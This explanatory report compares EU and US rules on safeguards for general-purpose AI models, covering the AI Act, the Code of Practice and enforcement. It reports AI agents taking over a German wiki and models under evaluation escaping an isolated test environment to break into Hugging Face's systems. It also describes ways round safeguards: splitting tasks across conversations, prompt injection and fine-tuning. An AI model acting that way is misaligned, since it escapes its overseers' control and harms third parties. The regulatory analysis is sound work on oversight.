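# How US and EU requirements differ on safeguards for general-purpose AI models

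## What safeguards are and how laws and contracts reach them

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can translate a contract, debug a program or explain a blood test. People could use some of these models' abilities to cause harm, so developers add safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent or limit harmful use or behaviour. The European Union and the United States have begun to regulate these safeguards in different ways. EU law requires the companies behind the most capable models to reduce the risks those models create. The United States has no equivalent federal statute, but several states require developers to publish safety plans, and consumer-protection authorities press for stronger filters.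 Some federal agencies, as customers, have asked for models that refuse fewer requests.

A developer builds a model by training a neural network on very large amounts of text, images or other data. Training produces the weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The public uses the model as part of a larger system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, illustrate the difference with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Some safeguards are in the weights and others are in the surrounding software, which matters to anyone who wants to change them.

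The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can do many distinct tasks well, however the developer brings it to market. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

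### The layers of safeguards

The innermost layer is training. After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions, so developers put it through a second round. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers also train the model on examples of refusals, in which it declines to carry out a request. They also attack their own models, then train on the attacks that succeeded. These methods give the model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than a fixed rule, and people can sometimes get around it, for instance by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and putting each one in a separate conversation. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025),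 from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, calls it an open question whether refusal training can be made reliable.

Filters are separate programs that check what the user types and what the model produces. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "classifiers", which are versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of violation each, with several running at once during a conversation. Because a filter is outside the model's weights, a developer can tighten it, loosen it or switch it off without retraining the model, but tightening it can also get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in the safety documentation for *GPT-5.6*, which reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Harmless users can retry a blocked prompt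 on a less capable model.

System instructions are text that the developer or a business customer places before every conversation. A bank might instruct its support assistant to discuss only the bank's own accounts. These instructions are easy to add and change but fairly weak, since the model processes them as text and a persistent user can sometimes persuade it to ignore them. A business that wants a stronger safeguard can restrict end users to a limited set of prompts, an option described in Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a page of advice for business customers.

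Developers also limit what each user can access. Anthropic offers security professionals three tiers of adjusted safeguards through its *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest is open to individuals who verify their identity. The highest is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows 25 users by default, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government.

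Monitoring catches what the earlier layers let through. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a business customer's access to the model if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the business has given each of its end users an identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user involved, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. Monitoring requires records, so Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its verification programme, except for some organisations that already hold an exemption.

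The last layer is the usage policy, the developer's written terms on what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use Claude through another company's app. It bans, among other things, weapons development, election disinformation and breaking into computer systems. Users who violate the policy risk a warning, slower service, suspension or termination.

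Developers combine these measures because each of them can fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a November 2025 update on technical safeguards, compare the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in another. According to developers' figures for models released up to mid-2025, attackers given ten attempts got a prompt injection (an input written to circumvent safeguards) to work about half the time. That rate had been falling, and later models may well do better.

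The full set of safeguards works only when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals but loses the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring. Even the trained safeguards are fragile once users have the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that users can undo "unlearning", a technique for suppressing dangerous knowledge in a model, by retraining it on fewer than 100 examples.

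### One request through the layers

Suppose an engineer gives a model the source code of a payment program and asks it to find security flaws. The model finds one, and she then asks for a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) to prove to her managers that the flaw is serious.

The first request usually goes through. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, all users can use the company's generally available models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. On the second request, the model may refuse because of its training, or a filter may stop the exchange, since Anthropic's classifiers can interrupt exploit validation. If the engineer is using another company's coding assistant, that company's system instructions may rule out security work. The filters allow more if her employer has been verified and has turned on the access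 for her. Monitoring may flag the account in any of these cases.

Anthropic's usage policy bans discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner", but permits the same work with the owner's consent. Whether the engineer is breaking the rules therefore depends on who owns the program and what they agreed to. Her request could be worded identically either way, so neither the model's weights nor a filter can determine from the text whether she has authorization. Verification programmes are an indirect way of checking.

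The technical safeguards and the usage policy will not always match. A filter can block work that the policy allows, and Anthropic accepts that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A burglar who falsely claims to own a building may also get help that the policy forbids.

Developers can also change the two separately. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) clearly demonstrates this on the technical side. Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for security professionals. The company ran the same set of advanced requests (exploit chains, bypassing log-ins, gaining higher privileges on a machine) against several configurations and counted how many each completed.

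| Configuration | What differs | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | All safeguards on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Cybersecurity filters removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Further training to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol made it barely more compliant on these tasks, and retraining accounted for nearly all of the increase. OpenAI designed the test itself, using the kind of request its ordinary models are most likely to refuse. The filters matter more for everyday defensive work, or there would be little reason to offer Daybreak Blue. But the result is a warning to customers and regulators who treat "the safeguards" as a single control.

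The written rules did not change. OpenAI applies its usage policies to all Daybreak use, and approved customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. A tester who uses GPT-5.6-Cyber on someone else's server without permission breaks the same rule as before, but with a far more helpful tool. The technical change can be as small as a setting. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, reduced refusals are off by default, and an approved user can turn them on for a request.

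A contract can change which uses of a model are allowed without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, in a December 2025 version, provides for contracts that let carefully selected government bodies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. The bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations still apply to those customers. Amending a contract in this way does not retrain the model, so a model that tended to decline such work before will still tend to decline it.

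### Four legal instruments and the bodies behind them

Public authorities can reach these layers in four ways. The main institution on the European side is the European Commission, the EU's executive, which supervises general-purpose AI models through a department called the AI Office.

In the US, authority is split among several state and federal bodies. State legislatures have passed the laws on "frontier developers", their term for developers of models trained above a set amount of computation, and state attorneys general do most of the enforcement. Congress could override or add to those laws but has not passed a statute of its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationwide. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, and the Pentagon, which buys for the military, also matter because they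 spend money.

| Instrument | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty to mitigate risk | The EU, through the AI Act; the Commission enforces it | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market, wherever they are based | The Commission can demand changes, restrict the model's sale or fine the provider |
| Duty to publish and follow a safety plan | US states, through laws such as California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The state can seek civil penalties |
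| Consumer-protection liability | The FTC and state attorneys general, under general consumer law | Any business that deals with the public, AI developers included | Investigation, then a lawsuit or settlement that can bring payments and court-ordered changes |
| Terms of government purchase | The buying agency, often on terms that the GSA or the Pentagon sets | Only companies that accept the contract, and sometimes their subcontractors | The agency can withhold payment, end the contract or take its business elsewhere |

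The EU's duty concerns results. The European Commission summarises it as a duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks". The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as help with major cyberattacks. The Commission's phrase does not prescribe refusals, filters or any other particular layer, so a provider can in principle choose its own mix. However, a provider that relied on its usage policy alone would have trouble arguing that it had mitigated much, because a document does little to stop a determined attacker.

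State laws start from a plan that the developer writes. Such plans existed before most of the laws, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The plans can be specific. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarize it, a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs safeguards and security controls, and a "Critical" rating halts development until these meet a stricter standard. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High for cybersecurity and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. Where the law requires a developer to follow its published plan, such a rating can have legal consequences, although the developer still writes the thresholds and mostly does the rating itself.

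Consumer-protection law predates AI and does not mention these layers, but an authority can apply it to them in two ways. It can argue that a product harmed its users unfairly, which in practice means arguing that the refusals or filters were too weak. It can also argue that the company deceived people about how safe the product was. The company's public documents can support a deception claim, because a usage policy that bans something its system does nothing to prevent may look like a broken promise.

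Of the four, only purchase terms regularly push towards fewer safeguards, and a developer can decline them by declining the sale. A developer that refuses may lose more than the sale, because the government may designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security. It restricts the supplier's use in government work and does not require a breach of contract. Purchase terms can address either kind of safeguard. An any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for every lawful purpose regardless of the developer's usage policy, changes only the written restrictions. An agency that also wants the model to stop refusing requests has to ask for a government version, which is a copy or configuration with different safeguards from the public product's. OpenAI's figures suggest that this may require retraining the model as well as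 removing its filters.

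## What the EU requires of the most capable models

The AI Act places two levels of duty on providers of general-purpose AI models, and only the upper level concerns safeguards. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

The lower level applies to every provider. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, part of an online edition of the law as amended up to July 2026, sets out four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider that releases its model, including the weights, under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties unless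 the model presents systemic risk. Article 53 does not require a model to refuse any requests or have any other safeguards.

### Which models count

The upper level, Article 55, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Article 51* puts a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

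An operation here is a single calculation, such as one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, or three times the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data towards the total, so a model can exceed the threshold after its main training run. The guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, according to the guidelines.

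Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total training compute before the run starts, and the notice can be due before the model exists. In the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It must supply evidence for this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

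Under the guidelines, a provider cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. A dangerous model with good filters is still classified as a model with systemic risk, and the filters count only as part of how the provider meets its duties. This seems right, because if good safeguards could take a model out of that category, the provider would no longer have any duty to maintain them.

The Commission also judges whether a model is among the "most advanced" relative to other models. If a model stays the same while its competitors improve, its provider has a better case each year for removing it from the group, even if it used more than 10^25 operations. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself.

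### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires a provider to test its model with up-to-date methods, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers that hold it against intruders.

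The EU requires safeguards through the duty to assess and mitigate risks, a single clause that names no technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* add that the measures should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate" and that the work continues throughout the model's lifecycle. The lifecycle begins with the large initial training run and includes every later version the provider makes. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. According to the guidelines, models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

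For anything more specific, a provider has to turn to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It went through several rounds of comment, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was open to written feedback until 30 March 2025. The final Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments.

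### How a provider decides whether to release a model

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will handle systemic risk. In it, the signatory describes the levels of risk it recognises and the safeguards it would need at each one. It also estimates when it will build a model that passes the highest level it has reached so far. The signatory has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

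Once the framework is in place, the provider identifies the model's risks. Samwald and colleagues specify four that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The provider must also search for other risks, guided by a broad list that ranges from major accidents to threats to privacy, democratic processes and public mental health. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm might occur.

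Next it analyses each risk by reviewing outside evidence, testing the model, tracing how harm could occur, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

The rules for testing are stricter than the rules for estimating. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it could. They must also guard against the model underperforming because it has detected the test. They get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because testing a model that refuses every dangerous question reveals little about what it would do if someone bypassed the refusals. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most such evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the provider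 searched early and found no one qualified.

The provider must judge the results against criteria it set in advance. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one above the model's current level. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings are tiers of this kind. The provider then adds a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests underestimated it, or the safeguards fail. Suppose a tier begins where a model can break into a well-defended company network without help. A provider with a sensible margin would treat a model that can complete most of the steps as having reached that tier.

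The provider may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, the provider has to take measures before continuing. It can hold the model back, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it. It adds safeguards and then repeats the assessment.

Security against theft is a separate commitment. The provider must name the attackers it intends to keep out. At a minimum, these include its own employees, as well as outside groups with roughly the capacity of ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The listed protections include encryption, background checks and strict limits on who can access the weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and the duty ends if the provider publishes the model's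 weights.

The provider reports the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model reaches the market. A provider acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. In the report, the provider must justify its decision to release the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also includes the topics the provider intends the model to refuse, the system instructions, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. The provider may redact the report only where national-security law requires it.

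### What Commitment 5 demands of safeguards

The Code's commitment on safeguards contains a single measure. It requires safeguards to be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the provider must take into account how it releases and distributes the model. The Code's two examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, in which a user words requests to get around the safeguards, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove them.

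The reference to release and distribution matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer's filters and monitoring don't apply to downloaded copies. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also control whether customers retrain it, whereas anyone who has the weights can try fine-tuning attacks for as long as they like. The same refusal training could therefore be sufficiently robust for a hosted model but far too weak for one with downloadable weights.

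Samwald and colleagues list eight examples of suitable measures. Several are the layers that developers already use: monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully, and staging access, for instance by limiting it to vetted users or holding back the weights at first. The list also includes cleaning the training data and providing tools that help other companies reduce the risk. The rest are more experimental and include identification and incident monitoring for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), defences against a model that subverts its own safeguards, and techniques that give high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour.

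These are only examples, so a provider can leave out any of them. They do not include the usage policy, although the Code elsewhere mentions licences and usage restrictions as ways to limit a model's availability when its risks are unacceptable.

The provider must also test its safeguards, and the more its case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. For example, if a provider argues that a model with dangerous biological knowledge is acceptable because a filter catches the relevant questions, it needs strong evidence that the filter works. The provider considers whether each safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented it, and how likely it is to become less effective. In the Model Report, the provider then describes every safeguard, explains how it meets the standard, and states its limitations.

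In the opening recitals, Samwald and colleagues encourage targeted methods that reduce a risk "while maintaining beneficial capabilities". Their example is reducing biosecurity risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness for medicine. They acknowledge that these methods take more technical effort. Providers don't have to make their models refuse as often as possible, though refusing every question about viruses might be a sufficient safeguard, if a crude one.

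The Code also allows versions of a model that refuse less. It lists access for vetted users as an example, so a programme like OpenAI's Daybreak for security professionals is not in itself a breach. But "the model" in the Code generally includes its most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. The provider must assess the risk from all of them together, and the Model Report must describe the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ.

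### Keeping the assessment up to date

The Code requires providers to keep assessing a model after they complete this process at release. They must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a set interval, a further amount of training or a wider release. If the results are worrying, they have to look more closely or run the full process again.

The provider must also monitor the model after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, looking for patterns of misuse in known malware and public forums, and gathering information about breaches of the provider's use restrictions. As part of this monitoring, the provider must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings,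 as long as they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The provider must review its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. It must update the Model Report whenever something materially undermines the case for release, such as a change in the model's abilities, a new use, a serious incident or near miss, or a discovery that the original tests were misleading. If the provider itself changes the model in a way that triggers an update, for example by giving it new tools, it must finish the new assessment before the change goes live. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or is about to be replaced by a more capable one.

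Not every new model needs the full treatment. A provider can use a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a given risk. The reference must have completed the whole assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out, the provider must know enough about how it works, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

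- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the two, in their safeguards or anything else, is likely to increase the risk materially.

A model that passes does not need independent outside evaluation for that risk. A frontier model will seldom pass, since companies usually release such models because they score higher. A copy with weaker refusals may well fail too, even with identical scores, because the comparison includes safeguards. The allowance for older models is more questionable, because a model that reached the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, and the provider makes the comparison itself.

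### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55 says only "without undue delay". Samwald and colleagues turn this into fixed periods, which vary with the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model's copying itself out | 5 days |
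| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Providers have more time to report a death than a hacked server, presumably because a breach can spread while the authorities wait, whereas it may take a while to establish that a model contributed to a death. The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Signatories also commit to checking police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to giving outsiders a way to report problems, which should make it harder for a company to delay reporting by not looking hard for incidents.

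The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report includes an analysis of the causes and of any safeguards that failed. Samwald and colleagues state that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission repeats this in its reporting template, which is described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

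The reporting deadlines depend on harm, so they fit some incidents badly. In 2026 OpenAI filed a report with the EU about a German wiki that its AI agents had taken over. Nobody had stolen anything or shown measurable damage, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing concrete harm. The article also raises a doubt about models that never reach the market. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for a separate break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The guidelines start a model's lifecycle at its initial training, but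 that is easier to apply to a model the company later sells than to one it never intended to sell.

### A model that turns out to be better at hacking

Suppose a provider releases a model in March. In tests, the model could find common software flaws but rarely turn them into working attacks, so the provider placed it in a middle tier for cyber offence and judged the risk acceptable with ordinary filters. In June, outside researchers connect the model to new tools and find that it can break into well-defended networks with little human help. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces a passage of the Act which acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

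The finding undermines the March tests. This is one of the Code's grounds for updating the Model Report, and it means the provider must repeat the full assessment. The provider writes new scenarios that include the researchers' tools. It repeats its tests with those tools attached and the safeguards removed, and brings in outside evaluators. It then compares the results with its tiers, leaving a margin in case someone builds even better tools in July.

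The new tests could easily take a month, while the model remains on sale. But a signatory may keep a model available only while it considers the risk acceptable, and it must act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. It therefore has to strengthen its safeguards early on. It might restrict advanced security work to vetted customers, lower its filters' threshold for blocking requests, and watch more closely for accounts that scan other people's systems. It might then retrain the model to refuse more. If nothing reduces the risk enough, it has to withdraw the model. A provider that has published the weights cannot do most of this, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

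The provider must also check whether its security is still adequate, since a model that can break into networks is more attractive to thieves. If it has used the March model as a safe reference for other models, it may have to find a new reference or put those models through the full process.

| What the provider has to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Restrict, strengthen or withdraw the model if the risk is unacceptable | Before it goes on making the model available; no number of days |
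| Finish the new assessment and update the Model Report | Within "a reasonable amount of time" of learning about the problem |
| Review the framework and correct it where necessary | Correction "without undue delay" after the review |
| Send the updated documents to the AI Office | Within five business days of approving them internally |
| Replace the model as a safe reference for others | Within six months of its losing that status |

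The firm deadlines in this table are for paperwork, and there is none for strengthening the safeguards, the step that protects people. A provider could spend weeks debating whether the risk is still acceptable. The AI Office could later dispute the provider's judgement, but it would have to argue about what was reasonable at the time.

So far there has been no serious incident, because the discovery has harmed nobody. Suppose a criminal group then uses the model to break into a regional electricity company. The provider has five days to report a serious breach once it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts the power supply, the deadline is two days. If a patient dies because a hospital loses power, the ten-day deadline applies to that death as well, though the provider would probably cover everything in its existing report.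 After filing that report, the provider must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

### Who signed the Code and who did not

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 signatories to the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as many smaller companies with no model near the threshold. OpenAI has since explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

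Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It therefore took on the detailed commitments about safeguards but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on the list of signatories either.

A company that stays out of the Code is still subject to Article 55. It has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and it reports to the AI Office on the measures it has taken. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the Code's one by one, so the Code partly serves as a standard even for companies that rejected it. Meta could use a different kind of safeguard from those in Commitment 5, but it would probably have to explain why its choice works as well. The Commission also warns that non-signatories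 may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

Signatories mostly gain convenience. The Commission focuses on whether they are following the Code, and may take their commitments into account when setting fines. But under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code is a temporary substitute until formal European technical standards are ready. Those standards would give providers a legal presumption of compliance.

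### Is the Code too vague, and do providers mark their own work?

The Code requires a provider to choose "appropriate" tiers, add an "appropriate" safety margin and implement "appropriate" safeguards. A reader could not tell from the chapter whether a particular filter was good enough.

Samwald and colleagues write in the recitals that the best ways of making these models safe are still changing, so the Code should leave room for better ones and reward providers who find them. They ask readers to interpret each measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so that a provider cannot easily use a literal reading to evade it. They expect providers to use at least the state of the art in many cases, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A list of mandatory filters from July 2025 would look dated by now and would have given providers little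 guidance on AI agents.

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. But "best practice" means whatever the providers of these models accept as best, so the regulated companies set part of their own standard. If they all settled for weak safeguards, those could count as best practice, and only the references to the state of the art and to the purpose of the rules would provide grounds for rejecting them.

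Other readers have found the text clearer. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. But people who try to apply it still have to interpret it. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to work out from the glossary what a "high-level description" of a provider's measures should cover. Even the European Commission has published a lengthy interpretation of one commitment. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the rules on who inside a company manages systemic risk, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist.

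That example is awkward for defenders of the Code, because the rules on internal responsibility are among its most specific. They describe an arrangement of committees and executives, and a company that adopts it can presume it has complied. Commitment 5 offers no such arrangement for safeguards. It may not be possible to write one, because safeguards, unlike an organisation chart, have to withstand people trying to defeat them.

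The complaint about self-assessment is stronger, because the provider defines the tiers, runs most of the tests, sets the margin and decides whether the result is acceptable. The Code of Practice includes several checks that make it harder to hide a bad result. Outside evaluators test the model, and researchers can publish unwelcome findings. The AI Office receives the provider's reasoning and raw samples from the tests, and can ask for more samples. Inside the company, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development.

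A provider can report its results honestly and still set its limits too high. Two companies with equally capable models could set their risk tiers at different levels and both still follow the Code's procedure. The Code contains no common figure for how much help with a cyberattack is too much, or for how often a jailbreak may succeed before a safeguard stops being "sufficiently robust". Outside evaluators cannot fully make up for this. The European Commission acknowledged in its 2025 guidelines that the field was still developing and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent. Until the AI Office rejects a provider's reasoning, or a court rules on what Article 55 requires, each provider will mostly decide how strong its own safeguards have to be.

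## How the EU enforces these duties

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could question a provider's judgement about its safeguards but could not force the provider to answer. The Commission now has formal powers, but on its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

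*Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets a later deadline of August 2027 for models released before August 2025. This probably matters little for the leading developers, which now mainly sell newer models.

### From a request to a fine

The powers escalate in five steps, and most of them have a condition attached.

| Step | Article | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Request for documents or information | 91 | A stated legal basis and purpose |
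| Evaluation of the model | 92 | Insufficient information from the provider, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request for further mitigation | 93(1)(b) | An evaluation that raises serious concern about a systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93(1)(c) | Only that the measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | 101 | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to reply |

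Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documents it is already required to keep, or for any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. The request must include a deadline and mention the fines for supplying incorrect information. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

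An evaluation goes further, because officials or independent experts test the model themselves. *Article 92* lets the AI Office do this after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the Commission can demand. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also tell the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which the provider could otherwise use to prepare for later tests.

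The third and fourth steps are both in Article 93. The Commission may ask a provider to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover paperwork, copyright and representatives in the EU. Oddly, this power does not extend to Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risk. If the Commission thinks that a model's filters are too weak, it can request better ones only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to withdraw the model without an evaluation, though a court would probably expect good evidence for such a drastic step.

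A provider can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding and close the matter. Under the implementing regulation, it can reopen proceedings if the provider breaches the commitments.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's substantive rules, mishandling a request for information, denying access for an evaluation, or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. It could therefore fine a provider with excellent safeguards for giving a misleading answer about them. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block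 market access* that refusing to answer is also sufficient grounds for a fine.

The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings before fining it. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. If fined, the provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

This process could take years, and a dangerous model might stay on sale throughout. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

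### The break-ins of 2026

The first test of these powers came from accidents during the developers' own evaluations. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to an early account from The Next Web, two models, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

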